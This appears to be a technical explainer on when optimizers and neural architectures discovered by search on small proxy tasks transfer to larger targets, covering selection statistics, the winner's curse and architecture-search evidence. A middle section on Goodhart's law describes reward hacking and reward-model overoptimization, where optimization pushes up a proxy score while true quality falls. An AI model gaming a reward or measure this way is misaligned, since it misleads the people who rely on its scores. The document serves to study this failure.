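# When Optimizers and Other Procedures Discovered on Toy Proxy Tasks Generalize to Real Targets

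## What it means for a procedure found on a proxy to carry over

Automated algorithm discovery uses computer search to find machine-learning methods that people would otherwise design by hand. These methods include network architectures (the arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections), optimizers (the formulas that adjust a network during training), and learning rules for agents that learn by trial and error. A search usually has to test hundreds or thousands of candidates, which would take too much compute on a large model. Researchers therefore search on a proxy task that takes less compute, then apply the best candidate to the target task, the larger or harder one they care about. Some candidates have kept working on the target task and others have failed.

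### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how steeply the loss rises when that parameter goes up. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

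θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θ stands for the parameters, gₜ for the gradient at step t, and η for the learning rate, which the researcher chooses. For example, if a toy network has one parameter, θ = 1, and its loss is (θ − 3)², the gradient is −4. With η = 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. With η = 1.1, the parameter moves to 5.4, the loss rises to 5.76, and every further step overshoots the minimum by more, which is called divergence.

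Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for everything, which suits language models badly, because gradients in different parts of the network differ greatly in size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an update rule that gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

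m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects for that. In the toy example the first gradient is −4, so m₁ = −0.4 and v₁ = 0.016. The corrected values are −4 and 16, their ratio −4/√16 is −1, and the parameter rises by α, or 0.001. A gradient a hundred times larger would produce the same step. Adam takes full steps when successive gradients are similar, but very small ones when they cancel out. If the next batch gave a gradient of +4, for example, the corrected average would shrink to about 0.21 and the parameter would move back by only 0.00005.

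Two optimizers related to Adam come up often. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay) and has long been the standard choice for language models. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the averaged gradient matrix, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, with an approximation of UVᵀ, so that all directions in the matrix get a step of about the same size.

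The choice of optimizer affects how much training costs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining made up over 95% of the training cost of the language model DeepSeek V3. An optimizer that reaches the same loss 1.4 times faster would cut the pretraining cost by nearly 30%. The choice also affects memory use. AdamW's two running averages take about 8 gigabytes for every billion parameters, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026). Laboratories do switch optimizers when they see a gain. Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). The choice of architecture or learning rule matters about as much, since an architecture determines what a network can compute and how much compute that takes, and a learning rule determines what an agent learns from its experience.

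### Two loops and the cost of a search

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes the search for an optimizer as two nested loops. The inner loop trains one model with a candidate procedure. The outer loop looks at how that training went and changes the procedure. In symbols, the search looks for the procedure φ that minimizes

E_τ [ Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ; φ, τ) ]

that is, the loss L summed over the steps n of an inner training run and averaged over a set of tasks τ. The outer loop can work by nudging the numbers inside a small neural network that acts as the optimizer, by mutating lines of program code, or by asking a language model for a better version. In each case, running it is called meta-training.

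The search takes so much compute because it is nested: each step of the outer loop needs at least part of an inner training run. Suppose a run on the target takes 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) and a run on the proxy takes one. Testing 5,000 candidates on the target would take 50 million GPU-hours, or almost six years on a thousand GPUs. Testing them on the proxy would take 5,000 GPU-hours, or five hours on the same machines. A single test of the winner on the target would then take twice as much compute as the whole proxy search. This is why published searches often cover thousands of candidates, with only a handful of reported target runs.

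Inner runs are often stopped early to save compute, but this distorts the search. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* points out that the score after a short run is a different function of the procedure from the score after a full run, and that the best procedure under one may not be the best under the other. Even a perfect search on the proxy could then settle on the wrong procedure.

Researchers detect such errors with a held-out test, on data, tasks or models that played no part in the search or the choice of the winner. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large generator of discovery problems built around this rule. For example, an agent might develop a loss function with feedback from the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the evaluator would then use it to train a classifier on CIFAR-100,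 which the agent had never seen. In tests with three language models as agents, the hand-designed baseline did slightly better relative to the agents on the hidden datasets than on the discovery datasets, though the error ranges overlapped. Clearer evidence came from the rankings, which changed from dataset to dataset within a single problem. Part of the danger comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, which is a problem even when proxy and target are alike.

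### How a target can differ from its proxy

The most familiar difference between a proxy and its target is model size. Muon's approximation of UVᵀ works well only when the weaker directions of the matrix are not too weak. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* tracked these directions in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that they weaken slowly as models grow in most layers, but almost in proportion to model size in some late layers. The fitted trend implies that settings that worked for small models will fail in those late layers at the largest scales unless engineers run more rounds of the approximation or choose better coefficients.

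A target can also require more training steps per run than the proxy did. Much of the meta-training for VeLO, an optimizer that is itself a neural network, used runs of 200 to 20,000 steps. When *VeLO* (2022) extended the runs to as many as 100,000 steps, the optimizer still worked on some tasks, but on others the loss stopped falling steadily and showed signs of instability.

A procedure that helps on one dataset can hurt when only the data changes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of Muon with an extra rescaling of its steps. The variant helped on two small language models and on an image task with equally common classes. But when they removed images from that task until the most common class was about a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, the variant raised the test loss by 11.71%. That comparison used only three random seeds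 (repeat runs from different random starting points).

On transfer across architectures, *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) found that learned optimizers generally did poorly on held-out tasks. It meta-trained them on either a small fully connected network that classified pictures of clothing or a small convolutional network that classified photographs. Architecture and data changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the poor results. Hand-designed optimizers had the same trouble when the best settings for one task were used on another.

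The type of task may also change. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) meta-trained an optimizer called ELO-Celo2 in under 7 GPU-hours. They used a network with one layer of 32 units and four image datasets shrunk to 8×8 pixels, then used the optimizer to train language models on web text.

Finally, the search can optimize a different quantity from the one the user cares about. In the main comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon's average loss over the run was 3.25% and 4.46% lower than AdamW's on the two language models when both optimizers used the same amount of data. At equal training time, AdamW led by 6.96% and 3.38%, because Muon's update took more than half of the training time. Those figures come from unoptimized code on one GPU and are weak evidence about large installations. Still, a search that scored optimizers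 by their loss after a fixed amount of text would have picked Muon, even though a user paying by the hour for that setup would have wanted AdamW.

### Three degrees of success

"It generalizes" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the procedure runs on the target without crashing or diverging, and the loss goes down. Some procedures fail even this test. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) calls divergence or poor performance outside the meta-training setting a primary limitation of learned optimizers. Some of the algorithms in the experiments by Goldie and colleagues failed because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the discovery datasets.

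A stronger claim is that the procedure beats a well-tuned baseline on the target. The strongest is that it keeps the advantage it had on the proxy. ELO-Celo2 shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. Huang and colleagues found that it reached a lower loss than tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters it still trained stably and beat AdamW, but it did worse than Muon, so whether it succeeded at that size depends on the baseline.

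Speedup is the usual measure of whether an advantage persists. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve for AdamW's loss as a function of training data, used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, and divided that by the amount the new optimizer used. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the new optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4×. They tested ten alternatives to AdamW, most of them designed by hand. The best reached about 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion, where the gain no longer showed up in tests of reading and reasoning.

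Other groups disagree about how general that decline is. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept a speedup of about 1.4× for Muon and two related optimizers from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by scaling the learning rate and weight decay correctly with the size of the network. With incorrect scaling, the advantage vanished quickly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a Muon variant with a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and the speedup grew with the length of training. At 8 billion parameters the variant also ended with a lower loss than AdamW, though there the experimenters chose both methods' settings by hand. So when an optimizer's advantage shrinks at larger sizes, the rule for choosing its settings may be what failed to carry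 over, rather than the update rule itself.

### Why the baseline needs the same tuning

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher chooses and training does not change. A discovered procedure comes with many of its constants already tuned by the outer loop over thousands of runs. If the baseline uses default values, the comparison measures tuning effort as well as the merit of the procedure. This distortion can be as large as the gains people advertise. Wen and colleagues sped up AdamW by up to 2× on a 100-million-parameter model by correcting one learning rate in a widely copied recipe.

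In a small experiment, *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared Muon with constant weight decay against a version whose decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both used the same settings, the new version appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. After each was tuned separately, the factor was 1.03. The shared setting had inflated the saving because it applied too much decay for both methods and hurt the baseline more. The small remaining saving was consistent across four seeds. In a coarser sweep over three model sizes, it grew with model size, but the two larger sizes were run with one seed each, and the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

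A fair comparison of optimizers has to account for which hyperparameters are tuned and over what ranges, as well as the number of trials. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reversed or erased published rankings just by tuning more hyperparameters. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gave AdamW 20 trials in a broad range of settings and 20 in a narrower range inside it, and the narrower range did markedly better on every task. The number of trials mattered in tests by Akhtar and colleagues, where Muon's expected shortfall from its best result was 13.66% with one randomly drawn setting, against 7.52% for AdamW. With ten settings, both shortfalls fell below 1%.

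Tuning the baseline and the discovered procedure equally on a large target can take too much compute, which is also why the search used a proxy. Twenty trials at 10,000 GPU-hours each would take 200,000 GPU-hours for the baseline alone. Researchers instead tune at small sizes and extrapolate, which adds error. In Xin's experiment, extrapolated settings worsened results by up to 0.0020 bits per byte at the largest size, about two-fifths of the advantage under study.

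These questions now matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because AI agents have begun to search for alignment methods on small models and public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods against deception, sycophancy and eight other failures, with about half an hour of training per method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took one of the best methods from an earlier search of this kind and applied it in Anthropic's production training. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

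## What happens when the best of many candidates is picked on a proxy

When a search tests many candidates on a proxy and keeps the top scorer, the winner's advantage usually shrinks on the target. Some of this shrinkage is statistical and would occur even if the proxy had no particular flaw. Its size depends on how many candidates the search compares and how closely proxy scores track target scores.

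### How much a proxy winner gains

Give each candidate a proxy score P and a target score T, where higher is better. Standardize both, so that 0 is the average candidate and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose also that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r. Then

T = rP + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of P. It stands for everything that affects the target score but not the proxy score. The search selects on P alone, so the winner's Z averages zero, like any other candidate's. This gives the selection formula:

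expected target score of the winner = r × mₙ

Here mₙ is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ is the distribution's density and Φ is its cumulative probability. This is a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) used the same decomposition to study researchers who try many analyses of their data and report one.

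| Correlation r | 10 candidates (mₙ = 1.54) | 100 candidates (mₙ = 2.51) | 1,000 candidates (mₙ = 3.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

Ten candidates at r = 0.8 give about the same gain (1.23) as 100 candidates at r = 0.5 (1.25). If the better proxy takes ten times as much compute per candidate, the two searches use the same compute and do about equally well. But mₙ grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), so adding candidates soon stops making up for a weak proxy. A search at r = 0.5 would need more than five million candidates to match 1,000 candidates at r = 0.8.

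These gains are averages, and a single search can do much worse. With 100 candidates at r = 0.5, the winner has about an 8% chance of scoring below the average candidate on the target.

The formula also assumes that candidates are independent, but hill-climbing and evolutionary searches produce groups of near-copies. In Biau's model, a correlation ρ between the scores of every pair of candidates multiplies the expected maximum by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected proxy score of 1.62, about the same as the best of 12 independent candidates.

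### Why finalists are hard to rank

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with the target over all candidates may still fail to pick out the best one, because the correlation is only about 0.48 among the tenth that score highest on the proxy. Statisticians call this range restriction.

It follows from the same equation. Keeping only the top scorers leaves the slope r and the leftover variance 1 − r² as they were, but it shrinks the spread of the proxy scores. If u is the standard deviation of P among the survivors, the covariance of P and T among them is ru² and the variance of T is r²u² + 1 − r². The correlation among survivors is therefore

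r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top tenth of a standard normal distribution, the cutoff is c = 1.28 and the average score above it is λ = 1.755. The variance of the scores above the cutoff is u² = 1 − λ(λ − c) = 0.17, so u = 0.41 and r′ = 0.48. For the top hundredth, r′ falls to 0.38.

Among the finalists, an extra point of P still predicts r extra points of T, but their proxy scores are too close together to separate them reliably. Two randomly chosen candidates differ by 1.13 on the proxy on average, and with a gap of that size the higher scorer is better on the target 86% of the time. If two finalists differ by 0.3, the higher scorer is better only 61% of the time. A correlation over all candidates, which architecture researchers often report, is therefore little help in judging whether the top candidate is better than the fifth.

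A proxy can also track the target less closely among the top scores than the normal model implies. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer) picks one. With N = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore decide the outcome while barely changing the reward model's average accuracy. In one of the paper's simulations, selection failed even though the proxy's overall ranking accuracy was 83%.

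### The winner's curse

The winner's score tends to overstate how well it will do later. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options, each worth zero. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

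In an algorithm search, much of this error comes from random seeds. Suppose that seed noise makes up half the variance of the proxy scores. Scores from a second run with new seeds would then correlate 0.5 with the first, so the best of 100 candidates should fall from 2.51 to 1.25 standard deviations above the mean when researchers rerun it. Moving to the real target causes a further loss.

When proxy scores are noisy, it can be better to test fewer candidates more times each. Suppose the noise-free proxy correlates 0.8 with the target, and the budget allows 400 runs. Testing 400 candidates once each gives an effective correlation of 0.57 and an expected target gain of 1.68. Testing 100 candidates four times each raises the correlation to 0.72 and the expected gain to 1.79.

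Repeating the whole search does not expose the bias. Biau worked out a case with 2,981 candidate analyses, each based on 100 observations, in which the true effect was zero. Across repetitions, the effect estimated by the winning analysis averaged 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.033, compared with 0.100 for an analysis chosen in advance. Two independent teams would thus report nearly the same false effect, although they would almost never pick the same analysis.

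One correction is to shrink each estimate toward the group average, with more shrinkage for noisier estimates. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the method to Smith and Winkler. Suppose that candidates' true scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and each run adds noise with variance 1. A candidate that scored 2.0 in one run shrinks to 1.0, while one that averaged 1.7 over four runs shrinks only to 1.36 and becomes the better choice. If all candidates have had the same number of runs, shrinkage corrects the forecast but doesn't change which one wins.

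### When more search makes the winner worse

So far, a larger search has never hurt, because r × mₙ rises with n, though slowly. Goodhart's law covers this mild case and a more harmful one, in which the search finds features that raise the proxy score but do nothing for the target, or damage it. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized.

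*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the outcome of selecting on a proxy can depend on how often extreme errors occur. In its model, the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. As the U required for selection rises, the expected V grows without limit if V has no upper limit and X has light tails, meaning roughly that large errors become rare faster than exponentially. If X has heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of V, the expected V returns to the average of the unselected population.

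A very high score can come from a moderately high V plus a moderately high X, or from one enormous error. Under a normal distribution, a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5, so the moderate combination is more likely. If the tail of X falls off as 1/x³ instead, an error above 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5. A record score is then most likely the result of one enormous error, and it contains almost no information about V.

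One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into this paper, objected that a return to the average is hardly catastrophic, since the search began there. It would still be a bad result for an algorithm search, because the average candidate is often much worse than a hand-designed baseline. Readers also criticized the independence assumption, which is a stronger objection. Gui and colleagues proved that selection can do worse than random choice, even with normally distributed errors, if the errors are largest for the worst candidates, because bad candidates then have the best chance of an extreme score.

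Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured such a decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then selected answers by the proxy score. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. For the best of n answers it followed

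R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and larger proxy models had smaller values of β and so less decline. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The first term, αd, resembles the selection formula, since both d and mₙ grow roughly as the square root of ln n. The second term cannot come from independent normal noise, because with such noise the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the term to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. An algorithm search can go wrong in a similar way, as with the hard-coded dimensions in the tests by Goldie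 and colleagues.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar rise and fall for training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons used to build the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, so even a large increase in data allowed only slightly more selection before the gold score fell.

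It is less clear how often real proxies fail among the highest-scoring candidates. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. With one of those models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. In their simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, a higher correlation delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it.

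Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, included this breakdown in their definition of reward hacking. They measured the correlation under a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. In a traffic simulation, average speed tracked commute times well under normal driving, but a policy trained to maximize speed made commutes worse than under the base policy. Likewise, a correlation measured on ordinary optimizers may not hold for the unusual ones that a long search produces. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing departures from the base policy can guarantee an improvement, and that a stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty. The same caution in an algorithm search would mean staying close to methods known to work and missing more original ones.

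### Several proxies and staged screening

Averaging several proxies helps if their errors differ. If k standardized proxies each correlate r with the target and s with one another, their average correlates

r √(k / (1 + (k − 1)s))

with the target. Four proxies with r = 0.5 reach 0.76 when s = 0.25 but only 0.54 when s = 0.8. Four small image datasets may be close to the second case, and if every proxy uses short training runs, no amount of averaging will reveal a method that fails in long ones. For reward models, Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced the harm from over-optimization. The title of one of those studies says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

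Staged screening tests every candidate on the smallest task, passes the best to a larger one, and repeats, so it uses most of its compute on candidates that did well in earlier stages. The search behind the optimizer Lion worked this way. If 1,000 candidates go through a proxy with r = 0.5, the top scorer has an expected target score of 1.62. Testing the top ten on the target, with negligible noise, and picking the best gives about 2.7. Doing the same with ten random candidates gives only 1.54, so the two stages together do much better than either alone.

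The first stage can still discard the best candidate. In this example, the candidate with the highest target score has only about a one in five chance of reaching the top ten on the proxy. Methods that help only at large scale are especially likely to be discarded, because the small task doesn't measure their main advantage.

### Simpler candidates and what learning theory guarantees

A simple candidate has less room to store details of the proxy tasks, and learning theory makes this idea precise. Suppose that a researcher fixes n candidates in advance, scores each between 0 and 1, and tests them on N tasks drawn independently from some distribution. By a standard bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's average score lies within

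√( ln(2n/δ) / (2N) )

of its expected score on new tasks from that distribution. The bound holds for all candidates at once, so it holds for the winner too. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.23 for 100 tasks and 0.07 for 1,000 tasks.

Many searches adjust continuous parameters, so they have infinitely many candidates. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) treats choosing an algorithm as a statistical learning problem and replaces the number of candidates with a dimension that measures how flexible the family of algorithms is. More flexible families need more tasks for the same margin. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2019) extends such bounds to any algorithm whose performance is a piecewise-structured function of its parameters, for example one that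 stays constant within regions and jumps between them. This covers many methods for clustering, integer programming and auction design.

All these guarantees apply only to new tasks from the same distribution. A thousand training runs on tiny networks can support a claim about the next tiny network, but not about one a thousand times larger. ELO-Celo2's jump from tiny images to language models was well outside any such guarantee. Simplicity may still help in such cases because a simple rule can encode fewer details specific to the proxy. But a simple rule can also be wrong at scale, and a strict limit on complexity may exclude the best method.

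### A final test used once

Only a test on the target can show whether a candidate works there. Biau proved that fresh data remove the selection bias, because the luck that made a candidate win does not affect the new result. This protection disappears if researchers keep reusing the same test and changing their method in response. If they try 20 equally good candidates on the final test and report the best, the reported score will exceed the true one by an average of 1.87 standard deviations of the test's noise. So if a candidate fails, the team can either stop or use another untouched test, which for a large model can mean another full training run.

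## Network architectures found on small image datasets

Neural architecture search (NAS) gives unusually direct evidence about proxies because researchers have fully trained every network in some small families, so they can compare each network's proxy score with its true result. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide NAS into the search space, which is the set of networks it can reach; the search strategy, which picks the next candidate; and the performance estimate, which scores that candidate. A proxy is a kind of performance estimate, but the choice of search space also strongly affected what carried over to the real targets.

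### NASNet's repeated cell

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues at Google (2017) searched on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. Their target was ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched for a small building block called a cell and fixed the layout around it by hand, because an entire network would have been tied to one image size. In this layout, stacks of identical "normal" cells alternate with "reduction" cells, which halve the height and width of the image representation. To move to ImageNet, the team stacked more cells and gave them more filters (feature detectors).

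Each cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the search chooses two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. The 13 possible operations include convolutions and pooling layers of several sizes. Each block takes five choices, so the two cells take 50 in total.

A small recurrent network, called the controller, sampled these choices. Each candidate network was shallow and trained for only 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The controller learned to propose better cells by using each candidate's accuracy on 5,000 held-back images as a reward. After 20,000 candidates, the team trained the top 250 to convergence on CIFAR-10 and kept the best one. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days.

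Only the design moved to ImageNet, where the networks learned their weights from scratch. The largest, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network, and used about a quarter less computation per image. SENet, a hand-designed network that was still unpublished, also reached 82.7% but needed 42.3 billion operations per image, compared with NASNet-A's 23.8 billion. A version of NASNet-A sized for phones reached 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the hand-designed ShuffleNet. The design also improved a system that locates objects in photographs, raising the best single-model score on a standard benchmark from 39.1% to 43.1%.

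It is unclear how much of this success came from the cell and how much from the layout. Zoph and colleagues placed the reduction cells by hand, doubled the filters whenever the image shrank, and chose the number of cells and filters separately for each target. Stacking random cells in the same way on ImageNet would have separated the two contributions, but they did not test this. They did run a random search over the same cells on CIFAR-10, and its best candidate scored over one percentage point below the controller's. But both scores came from 20-epoch runs, so the comparison shows only that the controller was better at raising the proxy score.

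Two related searches over slightly different spaces produced NASNet-B and NASNet-C, which reached 72.8% and 72.5% accuracy at the phone size. Like NASNet-A, both beat ShuffleNet, which suggests that features the three designs shared, including the layout and the training recipe, contributed to their accuracy, though each was also the winner of a search. The recipe clearly mattered, since on CIFAR-10 cutout, which masks part of each training image, lowered the error of a small NASNet-A from 3.41% to 2.65%.

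### Comparisons with random choice

By 2019 newer searches needed only a few GPU-days, mostly because the candidate networks shared one set of weights. The best known was DARTS, which mixes all possible operations at each point in the cell and adjusts the proportions by gradient descent. Three studies that year compared such methods with random choice.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much compute as DARTS. One version began training more than 700 random architectures and kept only the best quarter at each stage. The best one had an average CIFAR-10 error of 3.03%, against 2.78% for DARTS. In an earlier comparison, random search tried only 24 architectures and had an error of 3.29%. A second version, which used shared weights, reached 2.85%, although six independent runs averaged 2.92%. On a language-modelling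 task, the weight-sharing version did better than DARTS in one run (a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9, where lower is better) and worse in another (56.5).

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared search methods with picking a single architecture at random. This is a weaker baseline than random search, which picks the best of many candidates. They ran each search method ten times and trained its choices and the random ones from scratch with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy. Three of the methods beat that by 0.14 to 0.38 points, and the fourth fell 0.49 points short. On the language task, only one of the three methods tested did better than random choice, and the difference was well within the noise.

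In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight random ones from its own search space. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the method's architectures were worse on average than the random ones. The results ranged from 3.44% below the random average to 2.87% above it, with both extremes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets.

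Part of the explanation is that architectures in the search space differ little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Changes to the training recipe moved accuracy by over three points. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately poor set shifted the distribution of scores by only 0.18 points, while the number of cells, which people choose, had a much larger effect. This is the best available evidence on the question that NASNet left open, and it suggests that the hand-designed structure accounted for most of the performance, at least in this closely related space.

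With such small differences, random seeds can reorder the candidates. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, τ was 0.48, so the two rankings agreed on 74% of pairs. When they trained another 32 at two different depths, τ was 0.54, and some architectures moved by 18 places. Changing only the seed disturbed the ranking at least as much, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this reordering came from depth, although the researchers took it as evidence that rankings change with depth.

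Search can still be useful in other spaces or with a better proxy. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), notes that random search does well in carefully engineered spaces, where a large share of the candidates are strong, and poorly in large, diverse ones. Yu and colleagues also found that scores from shared weights had held the search methods back. They used NAS-Bench-101, a table of 423,624 small networks with known accuracies. With shared weights, a method called ENAS had a 7% chance of beating random search on the same budget. When it learned from the accuracies in the table instead, its chance rose to 90%. For another method, NAO, the chance rose from 62% to 92%.

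### Shorter runs on smaller networks

The simplest way to make a proxy cheaper is to train a smaller network for less time on smaller images. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *EcoNAS*, tested 200 such reductions on 50 random architectures. They measured how well each reduction preserved the ranking from full 600-epoch training, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

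Here K is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Spearman's ρ is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data. For example, if the scores are normally distributed, a τ of 0.48 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67.

Some networks' rankings changed a lot between short and full training. After 30 epochs, one network scored 82.42% and another 86.21%, but after full training the first scored 95.27% and the second 94.58%. Extending the short runs improved their predictions of the full ranking, with the largest gain between 30 and 60 epochs. Surprisingly, networks with fewer channels (narrower layers) usually predicted the full ranking better, even though they used less compute. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the wider networks overfitted in short runs.

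They then ran their own search method with three different proxies, which shows how a better ranking affected the final network:

| Proxy used in the search | Rank correlation ρ | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet's: full width and image size, 20 epochs | 0.65 | 21 | 3.20% |
| One-third width, 16×16 images, half the data, 60 epochs | 0.79 | 12 | 2.85% |
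| EcoNAS: under one-quarter width, 8×8 images, 60 epochs | 0.85 | 8 | 2.62% |

The more accurate proxies also used less compute. When transferred to ImageNet, the final winning architecture had an error of 25.2%, against 26.0% for a NASNet-A of similar size. A reliable proxy also reduces the number of finalists that need full training. Zhou and colleagues fully trained only five, compared with 250 for NASNet.

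Dong and Yang (2020) ran a larger test in *NAS-Bench-201*. They trained all 15,625 cells that can be built from six connections with five possible operations each, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and a small version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of about 0.97 with accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 0.82 with accuracy on the small ImageNet.

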